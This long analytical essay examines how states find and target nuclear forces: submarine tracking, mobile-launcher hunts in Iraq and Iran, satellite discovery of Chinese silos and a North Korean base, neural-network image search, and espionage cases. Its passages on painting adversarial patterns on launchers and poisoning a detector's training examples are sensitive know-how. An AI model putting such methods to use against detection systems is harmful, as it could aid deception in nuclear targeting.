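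The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to find submarines. In deep water, temperature and pressure bend sound into a layer where it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave patrol aircraft and attack submarines an approximate area to search, but not an exact position. Early Soviet SSBNs carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American submarines met them there and sometimes followed them for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American boats collided at least three times with submarines they were following.

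In the 1970s longer-range missiles allowed Soviet SSBNs to stay near home, in water too shallow for SOSUS to detect them at long range. The US Navy could still try to follow them out of port. It also built ships that towed very long listening arrays, and sensors that it could lay quickly around the Soviet bastions. American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea.

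This is good evidence that the navy could follow many Soviet submarines and was confident of destroying them. Soviet behaviour, informed by a spy ring inside the US Navy, also suggests that Moscow took the threat seriously. But most of the record on intercepted communications is still secret, and Jeremiah had held high command in the navy whose achievements he was describing. The early successes also depended on loud submarines passing through a narrow gap, and Russian submarines no longer need to pass through it.

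### Soviet mobile missiles

The evidence on mobile missiles is much weaker. The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. That July, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles targetable. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, American forces had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Meeting that requirement could still have left a quarter to a half of the launchers intact, so the aim was to limit the damage the Soviet Union could inflict rather than to disarm it.

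Long and Green explain how intercepted radio messages could have helped find mobile missile launchers. An SS-25 launcher travelled with guards, a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and a support vehicle with a field kitchen, and any of them might use a radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. But if analysts could read the messages and had learned over months which clearing a code name referred to, one report from the crew could reveal the launcher's exact position. The United States also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. In 1988 an Air Force analysis found that new procedures could give ten land-based missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes.

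Nobody outside the government knows how well any of this worked. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's part in the effort, and censors blacked out both. One account of satellites locating Soviet rail-mobile missiles by their radio traffic comes from a Russian officer, who was citing the Western press. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but predicted that sceptics would object to how often Long and Green wrote "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". That objection is fair for mobile missiles. The documents show that the United States tried hard, but the redactions don't reveal whether it succeeded, because censors might black out a success, a failure or a method still in use. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any time.

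### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were inaccurate and had conventional warheads, but destroying their launchers became a political priority because Washington feared that Israel would retaliate and break up the coalition.

Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, cites the official Gulf War Air Power Survey for a similar total of about 1,500 strikes on missile targets of all kinds and another 1,000 patrols that searched for launchers but attacked something else.

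During the war, American commanders announced that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, according to Time. Pilots and special forces claimed about 100 kills, although Iraq was thought to have only about 36 launchers. Afterwards, the US Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Almost all the reported kills seem to have been decoys, fuel trucks or other vehicles. UN inspectors also found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Some launchers may have been hit without leaving proof, but the campaign clearly destroyed far fewer than the coalition thought.

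The coalition had reason to expect this, because in a test before the war American aircraft had less than a 50 per cent chance of finding a launcher even when their crews had its exact coordinates. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, describes how Iraqi crews hid under bridges and in gullies, and had cut the time they needed to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to less than 30. Pilots saw launchers or launches 42 times, but could aim well enough to attack only eight times. When British special forces searching the desert found a target, aircraft took 50 minutes or more to attack it, and some teams gave up waiting and fired their own anti-tank missiles.

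Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the rest of the war. The Survey attributes the drop to disrupted supply routes and the danger to crews rather than to the loss of launchers. Firing picked up again in the last two weeks, and on 25 February a missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The Allies had a similar experience in the Second World War. They bombed 96 fixed launch sites for German flying bombs so thoroughly that Germany used at most two of them, but it switched to small camouflaged sites and averaged just over 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944.

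Long and Green call the Scud hunt, which sceptics of counterforce often cite, a misleading example. The coalition had not spent years mapping Iraqi hiding places, and Iraqi crews received their orders by landline or courier, leaving few radio signals to intercept. A Scud launcher also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to hide. The coalition used conventional bombs, which have to land close to the target, and took few risks because no Scud could reach the United States. Long and Green add that technology has improved since 1991. Stealthy drones can watch a road for hours, computers can combine intercepted signals from satellites, aircraft and ground stations in real time, and roadside sensors can be small enough to pass for rocks. The earlier calculation by Li, which cast doubt on tracking China's launchers, considered only radar satellites.

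The campaigns against Iran tested several of these points because Israel had prepared for years, used modern sensors and saw Iran's missiles as a grave threat.

### Israel's hunt in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme and missile forces in a twelve-day war in June 2025. This was arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers, according to the research institute CEPA. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage* reports that a *Foreign Affairs* article by Grajewski and Panda put the losses at about half of an estimated 400 launchers. These estimates imply that 200 to 240 launchers survived.

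Years of spying and sabotage helped Israel, which had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country before the war. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* reports that Israel then won control of the air in less than four days. Iran kept many launchers in mountain tunnels it called "missile cities". FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that once Iran's air defences had failed, Israeli aircraft could hit launchers as they came out and trap the rest by closing the tunnel entrances. Iran had also revealed some of its methods in earlier missile attacks, which Grajewski and Panda compare to "live-fire training exercises" for its enemies. Spies can watch a nuclear missile force's exercises, but they have no record of actual attacks to study.

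Iran still fired about 500 missiles. The first two waves totaled 150, and later waves had only tens. Israel claimed to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000.

### The longer campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and kept up their strikes until a ceasefire on 8 April. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes the first days of the hunt. Drones waited above the tunnels and attacked launchers as they emerged. Crews prepared as much as possible underground, which could take an hour, and could then fire within about ten minutes from a site they had practised on. An improvised site could add another 30 minutes. Satellites detected the heat of a launch and sent its position to nearby aircraft and drones.

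Iran tried to save launchers by scattering them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. But the launchers still needed new missiles, and the supply trucks gave clues to where the launchers were. The attackers also seem to have closed some tunnel entrances to force crews out through others that drones were watching. *Race to the Bottom*, by missilematters, gives much of the credit to prewar intelligence on where Iran stored its launchers.

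There is little public evidence about AI's part in this. *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?*, published by This is Beirut, cites unnamed experts as saying that AI-assisted analysis, satellites and better airborne sensors have together greatly shortened the time between finding a launcher and striking it. That is plausible, but The Irish Times' much fuller account explains the successes without mentioning AI. Operators who can watch a tunnel entrance by drone all day can spot a 20-metre truck coming out without advanced software.

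Estimates of Iran's losses changed a great deal between March and May. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (The Algemeiner, 2026) reported Israel's figures for March. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, writing for CNN, and *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Israel Hayom, 2026) gave the April figures. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) gave those for May.

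| Date in 2026 | Source of estimate | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | About 160 of 500, or 32% |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers |

The two April figures differ mainly because Israel left out launchers trapped in bombed tunnels and the United States included them. Israel's method makes sense for judging how much Iran could fire that week, but Iran then dug its way back into the tunnels. By early May, less than a month after the ceasefire, American intelligence estimated that about 90 per cent of Iran's underground missile sites were partly or fully usable again. The United States had sealed many entrances instead of destroying the tunnels because it was short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia.

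Some officials dispute the May estimate. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate that the leaked reports were "not accurate" but gave no alternative figure. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), which favours further strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers.

Israel's own figures suggest that most of the gains came early and that the hunt for Iran's missile launchers soon became harder. *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the estimate that two-thirds had been destroyed barely changed after another week of bombing. Over the following three weeks, the share left fell only from about 32 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. The surviving launchers were probably the ones that were best hidden or had the most careful crews.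 Mauro Gilli, a professor in Berlin, had told The Irish Times that the hunt would get easier because more aircraft could chase each remaining launcher.

Iran fired much less as the war went on. It launched as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on one day later that week. The Soufan Center (2026) suggests that American officials sounded optimistic because they were counting Iranian attacks rather than surviving weapons. The number of attacks can fall because launchers have been destroyed, trapped or held back. According to FDD, Iran relied more on drones and saved its missiles near the end of the war, but it was still firing some in April. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders, and that crews might be using field telephones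 or messengers to keep their communications from being intercepted.

In November, American officials thought that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. The same newspaper's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* gives an estimate of at least 1,700. At 50 a month, Iran could have built about 350 since the ceasefire, so most of the missiles must have survived the war. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such estimates could be "extremely low confidence" even with access to all the classified information.

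### Russian bombers and Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases inside Russia with small drones it had hidden in cargo trucks. CSIS reports that the operation took 18 months to plan and hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Some experts estimated that it had damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

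That percentage is high partly because many Russian bombers were not fit to fly, and it includes aircraft that Russia might repair. Kristensen and Korda still counted 60 nuclear bombers in Russia's force in January 2026. Even so, Ukraine seriously damaged the bomber force of the world's largest nuclear power without nuclear weapons, long-range missiles or control of the air.

The operation required very little tracking because bombers parked in the open are visible to commercial satellites. The difficult part was getting the drones close enough without being caught. Shelters, guards and truck inspections would make a repeat harder. Russia kept its silos, submarines and mobile missiles, so the attack did not come close to removing its ability to retaliate. A similar attack would be more dangerous to a state that relied mainly on bombers.

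### A hunt that must succeed at once

An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have far less time than Israel had. After twelve days of bombing in 2026, Israel thought Iran still had about 160 usable launchers. If those launchers had carried nuclear weapons, the campaign would have been a disaster for Israel long before then.

Firing revealed the positions of some Iranian launchers. Finding launchers this way was useful against Iran, because crews had to reload and use each one again. It would not help much in a disarming strike, since a nuclear launcher that has fired once may already have destroyed a city.

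Trapping launchers underground has a similar weakness. It can keep an enemy from firing them for days, and a nuclear attacker could use that time to hit the tunnels again. But if the attacker stopped, as the United States and Israel did in April, the crews might dig themselves out and retaliate weeks later. Israel treats a buried launcher as gone, which would be a dangerous way to judge whether a disarming strike had worked.

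Drones could also wait over Iran's tunnels because its air defences had collapsed. Russia and China have much stronger air defences. CSIS doubts that the United States could be sure of controlling the air in a war with China, and notes that many American conventional missiles could not reach silos deep inside China. The United States might also run short of such weapons. In its war with Iran, it used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, almost as many as it had left afterwards.

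In other ways a nuclear attacker would have an easier task. Its warheads would not have to land as close to their targets as conventional bombs. It might also catch most launchers in their garrisons, whereas by 2026 Iran had already been through one war and expected another. Nuclear commanders want reliable control over their crews, so they may be less willing than Iran was to rely on messengers and local initiative, which could leave the attacker more signals to intercept.

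CSIS adapted Wu's model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what these advantages might mean for China. An American strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 of China's mobile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them, even if China's forces were on high alert. The estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China disperses its launchers to underground sites that the United States has some chance of finding. CSIS still concludes that limiting the damage from Chinese retaliation would be very difficult, partly because the attack would use too many of the warheads the United States needs to deter Russia.

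Wartime claims about destroyed launchers proved unreliable in Iraq, and again in Iran even though the attackers had drones overhead for weeks. Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* that after a month of war, American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the missiles. Another third were probably damaged or buried. A leader who had ordered a disarming strike would have to decide within minutes or hours, and with worse information, whether to fire again.

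A conventional air campaign can also threaten nuclear forces even when the attacker does not intend to destroy them. In May 2025 India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan, in what Perry World House describes as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. Aircraft, missiles and command posts can serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If such strikes hit a site Pakistan used for its nuclear weapons, its leaders would have to judge very quickly whether India had made a mistake or was starting a hunt like the one Israel conducted in Iran.

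## What commercial satellites and machine image analysis have exposed

Academics and amateurs have found nuclear sites that governments never announced, mostly by studying satellite pictures that anyone can buy. They did this without the spies, drones and military satellites that Israel and the United States used to hunt Iran's launchers. Other people can check the same pictures, so this evidence is easier to trust than a government's claims. A well-funded intelligence agency could find at least as much.

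### China's silo fields

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found the first of China's three new silo fields in 2021, in the desert near Yumen. According to *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021), the large shelter over each construction site revealed what was being built. Analysts had already seen such shelters at Jilantai, a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo were visible outside them.

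Most of the shelters were inflated domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each covering about 4,125 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The shelters hid the details of the silos from satellites, kept out sandstorms and stopped the concrete from freezing, but they made the field as a whole much easier to spot.

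Eveleth used pictures from the company Planet, whose small satellites photographed the area almost every day. Each pixel covered three metres by three, so a dome filled about 460 pixels. Other commercial satellites take much sharper pictures, but each picture covers only about 30 square miles. Covering the Yumen field would take about two dozen such pictures, and covering China once would take more than 120,000. Lewis and Eveleth think nobody could have found and mapped the field from these sharper pictures alone.

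Other features supported the identification. The shelters stood about three kilometres apart in a regular pattern. Images taken before the shelters went up showed circular pits at some sites. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from groups of ten silos to what may be launch control centres. The Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) put the number of sites at 119, while Lewis and Eveleth counted 120, which is still the accepted figure.

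Once analysts knew what to look for, they reported the other two fields within six weeks. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, found one near Hami, 380 kilometres from Yumen. The group's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported only 14 domes and 19 cleared plots, but predicted about 110 silos from the outline of the grid. Kristensen and colleagues now count the same number. On 12 August a US Air Force research institute disclosed the last field, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. It has 90 silos in a less regular layout.

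These discoveries were quick but not immediate. Work at Yumen had begun in March 2020, about 15 months before the news broke. Lewis and Eveleth first dated the start of construction to after February 2021, then corrected themselves when they reviewed older images. The first 11 shelters were solid buildings rather than domes, which may have made them harder to notice.

For some months the Federation of American Scientists called the sites "suspected" silos and warned against confirmation bias. Wind turbines elsewhere in China stood in a similar pattern, and only sharper images ruled out that explanation. A commercial radar satellite imaged the inside of one of the domes at Yumen, but the image showed little more than the frame of the airlock and some activity in the middle. The best evidence came when crews took down more than 40 shelters across the sites, exposing what looked like silo hatches.

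American military officials appeared to confirm the finding in 2021, and the Pentagon's 2025 report on China lists all three fields as missile brigades. China has barely acknowledged the fields but has not denied that they exist.

Satellite pictures are much less useful for counting weapons. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, although they have not seen widespread loading there. In April and May 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low to load missiles under. Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing the silo lids, because American intelligence had reportedly found that corruption had left China with faulty ones. Without that leak, they could not have told from the pictures what the crews were doing.

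The discovery probably did little to help the United States attack the silos. They do not depend on concealment, and American spy satellites would almost certainly have found them anyway. Commercial imagery changes more for countries without good spy satellites, which can now buy much of the same information.

### A missile base in North Korea

North Korea hides its bases more carefully. *Undeclared North Korea* (2025), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes one at Sinpung-dong, in a narrow wooded valley 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. CSIS thinks it is one of about 15 to 20 missile facilities that North Korea has never declared. The study draws on 35 satellite images, declassified documents, and interviews with defectors and officials.

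An American spy satellite photographed the valley in 1984, when it held only small farms and logging camps. Later pictures show North Korea building a headquarters, barracks, an underground complex, and two concrete shelters where crews can arm, fuel and check missiles. The tunnel entrances are about 5.5 metres wide, enough for any launcher North Korea is known to have. Trees and bushes now make the entrances hard to find except in winter, but pictures from 2011 and 2014 that show them under construction remain in a commercial archive.

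CSIS estimates that the base holds six to nine intercontinental missiles, but this is a much weaker finding than the location of the tunnels. CSIS inferred the size of the unit from the buildings, interviews, and what it knows of other North Korean missile units, not from a count of missiles or launchers in the pictures. It has not confirmed the type of missile.

CSIS also cannot explain two open structures with earth banks around them, each roughly the size of a launcher. Its analysts first took them for tunnel entrances, then for emergency launch sites that would let a crew fire without leaving the base. They now think the structures may be unfinished warehouses. An attacker would want to know which explanation is right, but the structures have not changed since 2014, so more pictures of the same kind may not help.

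No one found this base by satellite alone. Joseph Bermudez, who has studied North Korea's missile bases since 1985, first heard its name from defence and intelligence officials in the 2010s. The detailed public study appeared about 11 years after North Korea had largely finished building it. The case is good evidence that outsiders can describe a hidden base in detail, but weaker evidence that they would find another without a tip.

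Governments sometimes release the clues that expose their own facilities. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by Jeffrey Lewis used a North Korean propaganda video from 2013 to look for a factory that assembled missile launchers. The team built a three-dimensional model of the hall in the video, including its unusual windows. They used defectors' accounts and social media to narrow down the region, then searched satellite images and found two buildings that matched the model.

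### Searching by machine

All these searches relied on people looking at pictures. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri tested how much of that work a neural network could take over. They searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence sites, which are easier to recognise than most nuclear sites because they usually have four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring.

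For comparison, three students with experience of satellite images searched the whole area by eye. They knew nothing about missile sites before an hour's briefing. The public list the researchers started from had 14 sites in the area. All three students found the same two unlisted sites, bringing the total to 16.

Marcum and colleagues trained the network on only 94 Chinese sites, all outside the search area. They rotated, flipped and shifted pictures of these sites to make almost 900,000 training examples. They then divided the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each about 250 metres across. The network marked about 9,300 squares as likely sites, and a program grouped neighbouring ones into about 2,100 candidates. People then had to look at these candidates, which covered 0.15 per cent of the search area.

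| Search | Average human time | Real sites found, of 16 | False sites reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| By eye, three experienced students | 60 hours | 12 to 15 | 0 to 2 |
| With the network, four beginners | 42 minutes | 11 to 15 | 0 or 1 |
| With the network, two experts | 43 minutes | 15 | 0 |

The beginners did about as well as the experienced students in roughly an eightieth of the time. That excludes about 13 hours of computing, but computers can run overnight, and a government could use more of them.

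No one in the assisted search could have found all 16 sites, because the grouping program had discarded one of them. The network had detected that site with more than 99.99 per cent confidence, but no neighbouring square had also scored highly. People who check only the results a machine shows them can remove false alarms but not recover sites it has left out.

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues at the same laboratory used a better network to reduce the list to 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites. They then used other networks to look for launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles within each candidate. The best combination that kept all the real sites left 39 false ones. A stricter version left 11 false sites but missed one real site.

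Both experiments are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They still show that a network helps by making it practical to search a whole country repeatedly, which no team of human analysts could do. Shaw and colleagues expect computers to take over more of the skilled work too, such as looking for patterns and anomalies.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can make many errors over a large area. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that one with 99 per cent accuracy would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Lebanon.

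A much better detector might wrongly flag only one image tile in 10,000. Over ten million tiles, it would still flag 1,000 false sites. If there were 100 real sites and it found 99 of them, only 9 per cent of the 1,099 flagged sites would be real.

This list would be useful to an analyst looking for new bases. Checking it at ten minutes per site would take less than five working weeks, and the bases would not move in that time. For doubtful sites, the analyst could order sharper images or wait for a crew to take down a shelter.

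A strike planner with the same list would need 2,198 warheads to aim two at each site, more than the United States has deployed. If the targets were mobile, the planner would also not have weeks to check them. Scanning the area every ten minutes would produce up to 144,000 false alarms a day. Software could learn to ignore a barn it had mistaken for a launcher the day before, but a lorry that had moved would be much harder to rule out.

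Better AI could solve much of this problem. A detector that wrongly flagged one tile in a million would produce only ten false sites per scan, few enough for a planner to attack them all. But a detector that found 99 of 100 launchers would still miss one, which could be used to retaliate.

Launchers are also harder to recognise away from their bases. In tests, one of Cannaday and colleagues' networks recognised 99.7 per cent of air-defence launchers. Another version, trained with pictures of empty launch pads as examples of what not to flag, recognised 97.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the extra examples forced the network to identify launchers by the vehicle rather than the pad. If so, the first version had partly relied on the pad, which would be absent when a launcher was parked in a wood.

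That first version also wrongly detected launchers in 0.6 per cent of the tiles that had none. At that rate, a search of 10,000 square kilometres in 32-metre tiles would produce about 60,000 false detections. Cannaday and colleagues ran their launcher detectors only around candidate sites.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered pictures

China has tried to fool satellites for decades. Declassified American reports describe covers and camouflage nets over its silos in the 1970s and 1980s. According to a 1992 history that Lewis and Eveleth quote, China also dug many shallow holes and disguised them as silos.

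The new fields may work in a similar way, with real silos but fewer missiles than silos. Lewis leans strongly towards this explanation, while Eveleth is neutral. The United States considered such a "shell game" in the late 1970s. It planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union never knew which were full. Image analysis can find every shelter and still not defeat this scheme, because full and empty shelters look the same from above.

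An attacker would have to watch for loading, perhaps for years, to work out which silos are full, and crews could hide it under a cover. An intelligence agency might also tell full silos from empty ones by differences in guards, maintenance or radio traffic, so the owner would have to treat them all exactly alike.

Since 2013 computer scientists have shown that small, calculated changes to a picture can make a neural network misread it, even when a person notices nothing odd. A missile crew could try to exploit this by painting a calculated pattern on a launcher's roof or printing it on the netting.

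This would be difficult. In a picture with half-metre pixels, an 18-metre launcher is about 36 pixels long and six wide, so fine details would blur. The pattern would also have to work from different angles, in changing light, and against a network the designer had probably never seen. Paint would barely change a radar image. But a pattern that worked could be very effective, because a launcher the software missed would never reach a human analyst, like the air-defence site that the Missouri program discarded.

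A state could also corrupt the examples a network learns from. The Missouri network trained on 94 Chinese sites from a public list. Adding a dozen convincing fakes would have made more than a tenth of its examples false. Changing a site's layout may be less effective. One of the two new sites had a half-ring of pads unlike any other Chinese site in the researchers' collection, and the network still found it.

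Shaw and colleagues report that Edward Geist of RAND expects it to become easier to plant false data in an enemy's systems than to detect it. Geist thinks Russia is already buying weapons with this in mind. Deception is harder on a large scale, as China's silo fields show. China could hide the inside of a silo under a dome, but it could not hide 320 building sites in open desert.

### New vulnerabilities and new reassurance

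Outsiders can now buy more than satellite pictures. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, including Jeffrey Lewis, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear risks. The researchers conclude that secrecy "cannot deliver the same nuclear survivability benefits it did in the past".

Their main concern is the people who run nuclear forces. Phones, apps and security cameras record where these people go and what they do, and companies sell some of the data. When a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, Russia blamed the soldiers' use of mobile phones for giving away their position. An enemy might use similar data to identify missile crews, and then deceive, blackmail or distract many of them at once. One expert imagined attacks planned over years that could reduce a country's ability to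 retaliate by 10 per cent or more.

A loss of 10 per cent would not disarm a large nuclear power, though it could add to the damage from other attacks. The report collects expert opinions, without claiming that the experts agreed, and does not test what commercial data can reveal. Its conclusion about secrecy is convincing for bases and the people who work at them, but much less so for a submarine at sea, where the crew's phones have no signal.

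The same technology could make nuclear forces safer. Shaw and colleagues suggest that more sensors and better analysis could reduce false warnings of attack, and that large networks of small satellites would be harder to destroy than the few large ones the United States has relied on. Governments could also use commercial data to check whether others are keeping their promises. Such checks have become more valuable since New START lapsed, although images can confirm the number of silos much better than the number of warheads.

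One expert proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify more without giving away targets. These proofs show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With electronic tags on its warheads, a country might prove that all of them were inside a declared area without revealing where. This is still only an idea, and a military would have to be sure that an enemy could not use the tags to find the weapons.

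### Bases that stay put and launchers that leave

Finding a large fixed site is now routine. Construction takes months or years, leaves roads and heaps of soil, and often follows a standard design. One clear picture taken during construction is enough to find the site, even if no one looks for it until years later.

Searchers have no such advantage with a mobile launcher. At Planet's three-metre resolution, it appears as a streak about six pixels long, and it can move hundreds of kilometres before the next day's image. Tracking it would require something like the radar satellites the United States is now building up.

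Even at known sites, outsiders seldom see the launchers themselves. Marcum and colleagues could not reliably tell active air-defence sites from abandoned ones in a single picture, because crews often move the launchers or park them indoors. Kristensen and colleagues estimate from the number of garages that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, one of its newest mobile missiles. In a picture from March 2026, they spotted what may have been a DF-41 launcher at the missile's base, but they could not rule out a newer type whose launcher looks the same.

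In March 2022 a satellite happened to photograph about 24 launchers for a shorter-range Chinese missile during an exercise on a row of new launch pads along a valley road. The picture was soon useless for aiming, but it showed where crews train and how they space their vehicles, which could help an attacker decide which roads to watch in a crisis. CSIS believes that North Korea's crews would also leave their base for launch sites they had surveyed in advance. A state can make such knowledge less useful by preparing many more sites than it needs and keeping some out of its exercises.

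## Spies, network intrusions and leaked documents

Satellite pictures can show where a base is, but not when its submarines sail, how its crews check that an order is genuine, or what lies behind a tunnel door. Spies and hackers have stolen information of this kind, and careless employees have revealed it. The damage depends on how soon the information goes out of date and whether it helps anyone find or disable a weapon.

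### The Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist, ran the radio room of an SSBN, then moved to the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. In October 1967, short of money, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and ran the spy ring until the FBI arrested him in 1985 (USNI News, *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal*, 2014).

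The most valuable things Walker sold were key lists, the settings for the navy's cipher machines. To read an intercepted message, an enemy needs both the right machine and the right settings. In early January 1968, Walker delivered settings for a machine called the KW-7, and later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship with a KW-7 on board. Within two days, a plane left for Moscow with nearly 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union could decipher American naval messages from 1967 to 1983.

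Unlike most stolen documents, key lists can keep giving an enemy new information. A list of next month's settings lets the enemy read orders as soon as the navy sends them, while last month's list works only on messages the enemy has already recorded. Walker claimed that he sold mostly old lists and that the KGB told him to avoid future ones, though few commentators believe him. But if the KGB wanted only two deliveries a year, as he also said, the Soviets could have read current messages for only a couple of months each year.

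Boris Solomatin, the KGB officer who recruited Walker, said even old messages helped Moscow learn "how your military actually thinks". He considered Walker the main Soviet source on American missile submarines. Solomatin had some reason to praise the case, since it had won him a medal and a promotion.

It is less clear that the ring made American SSBNs easier to destroy. *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985), a newspaper report published within weeks of the arrest, said that the ring might have given Moscow clues to their locations. *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, another press report, said the navy thought its submarines' most vulnerable period had ended in 1969. An SSBN on patrol receives orders but hardly ever transmits, so the navy's messages would have given only indirect hints of its position. American intelligence still believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union needed a technical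 breakthrough to find SSBNs at sea. That assessment is reassuring, but the same government had failed to detect the ring for 18 years.

The Walker ring may have strengthened the Soviet second strike more than it weakened the American one. The Independent credits Walker's material with helping Moscow make its submarines harder to detect, and many accounts say he showed the Soviet navy how closely the Americans were following them. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* repeats a story that some sailors called one quieter class of Soviet attack submarine the "Walker submarines". The nickname is hearsay, and Soviet designers had other reasons to reduce noise.

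### Vanunu and Israel's arsenal

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave London's Sunday Times photographs and a description of an underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome shortly before the paper published the story in October 1986, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Vanunu said that the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Scientists advising the newspaper used this figure to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. The size of the arsenal is still uncertain, and Kristensen and Korda now put it at about 90.

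Knowledge of how Dimona worked could stay useful for decades, but it would not have helped an enemy much with a disarming strike. Vanunu had worked on production and did not reveal where Israel would keep its warheads, aircraft and missile launchers in a war. Bombing Dimona would have stopped new production but left the existing weapons intact. His disclosure may have helped Israel deter its enemies by persuading them that it had more weapons than they could find.

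### Intrusions at the US nuclear weapons agency

Hackers have twice entered computers at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that builds and maintains American warheads. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that the NNSA was among the targets of a campaign that used compromised software from the company SolarWinds. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, and Russia denied involvement.

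An Energy Department spokeswoman told The Hill that the malware had reached only "business networks", not the systems essential to national security (*Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*). According to DW, she denied a Politico report that the damage went further. Her statement began with "at this point" because the investigation had only just begun (CyberScoop, *Energy Department finds SolarWinds-related malware on IT networks, says critical systems unaffected*).

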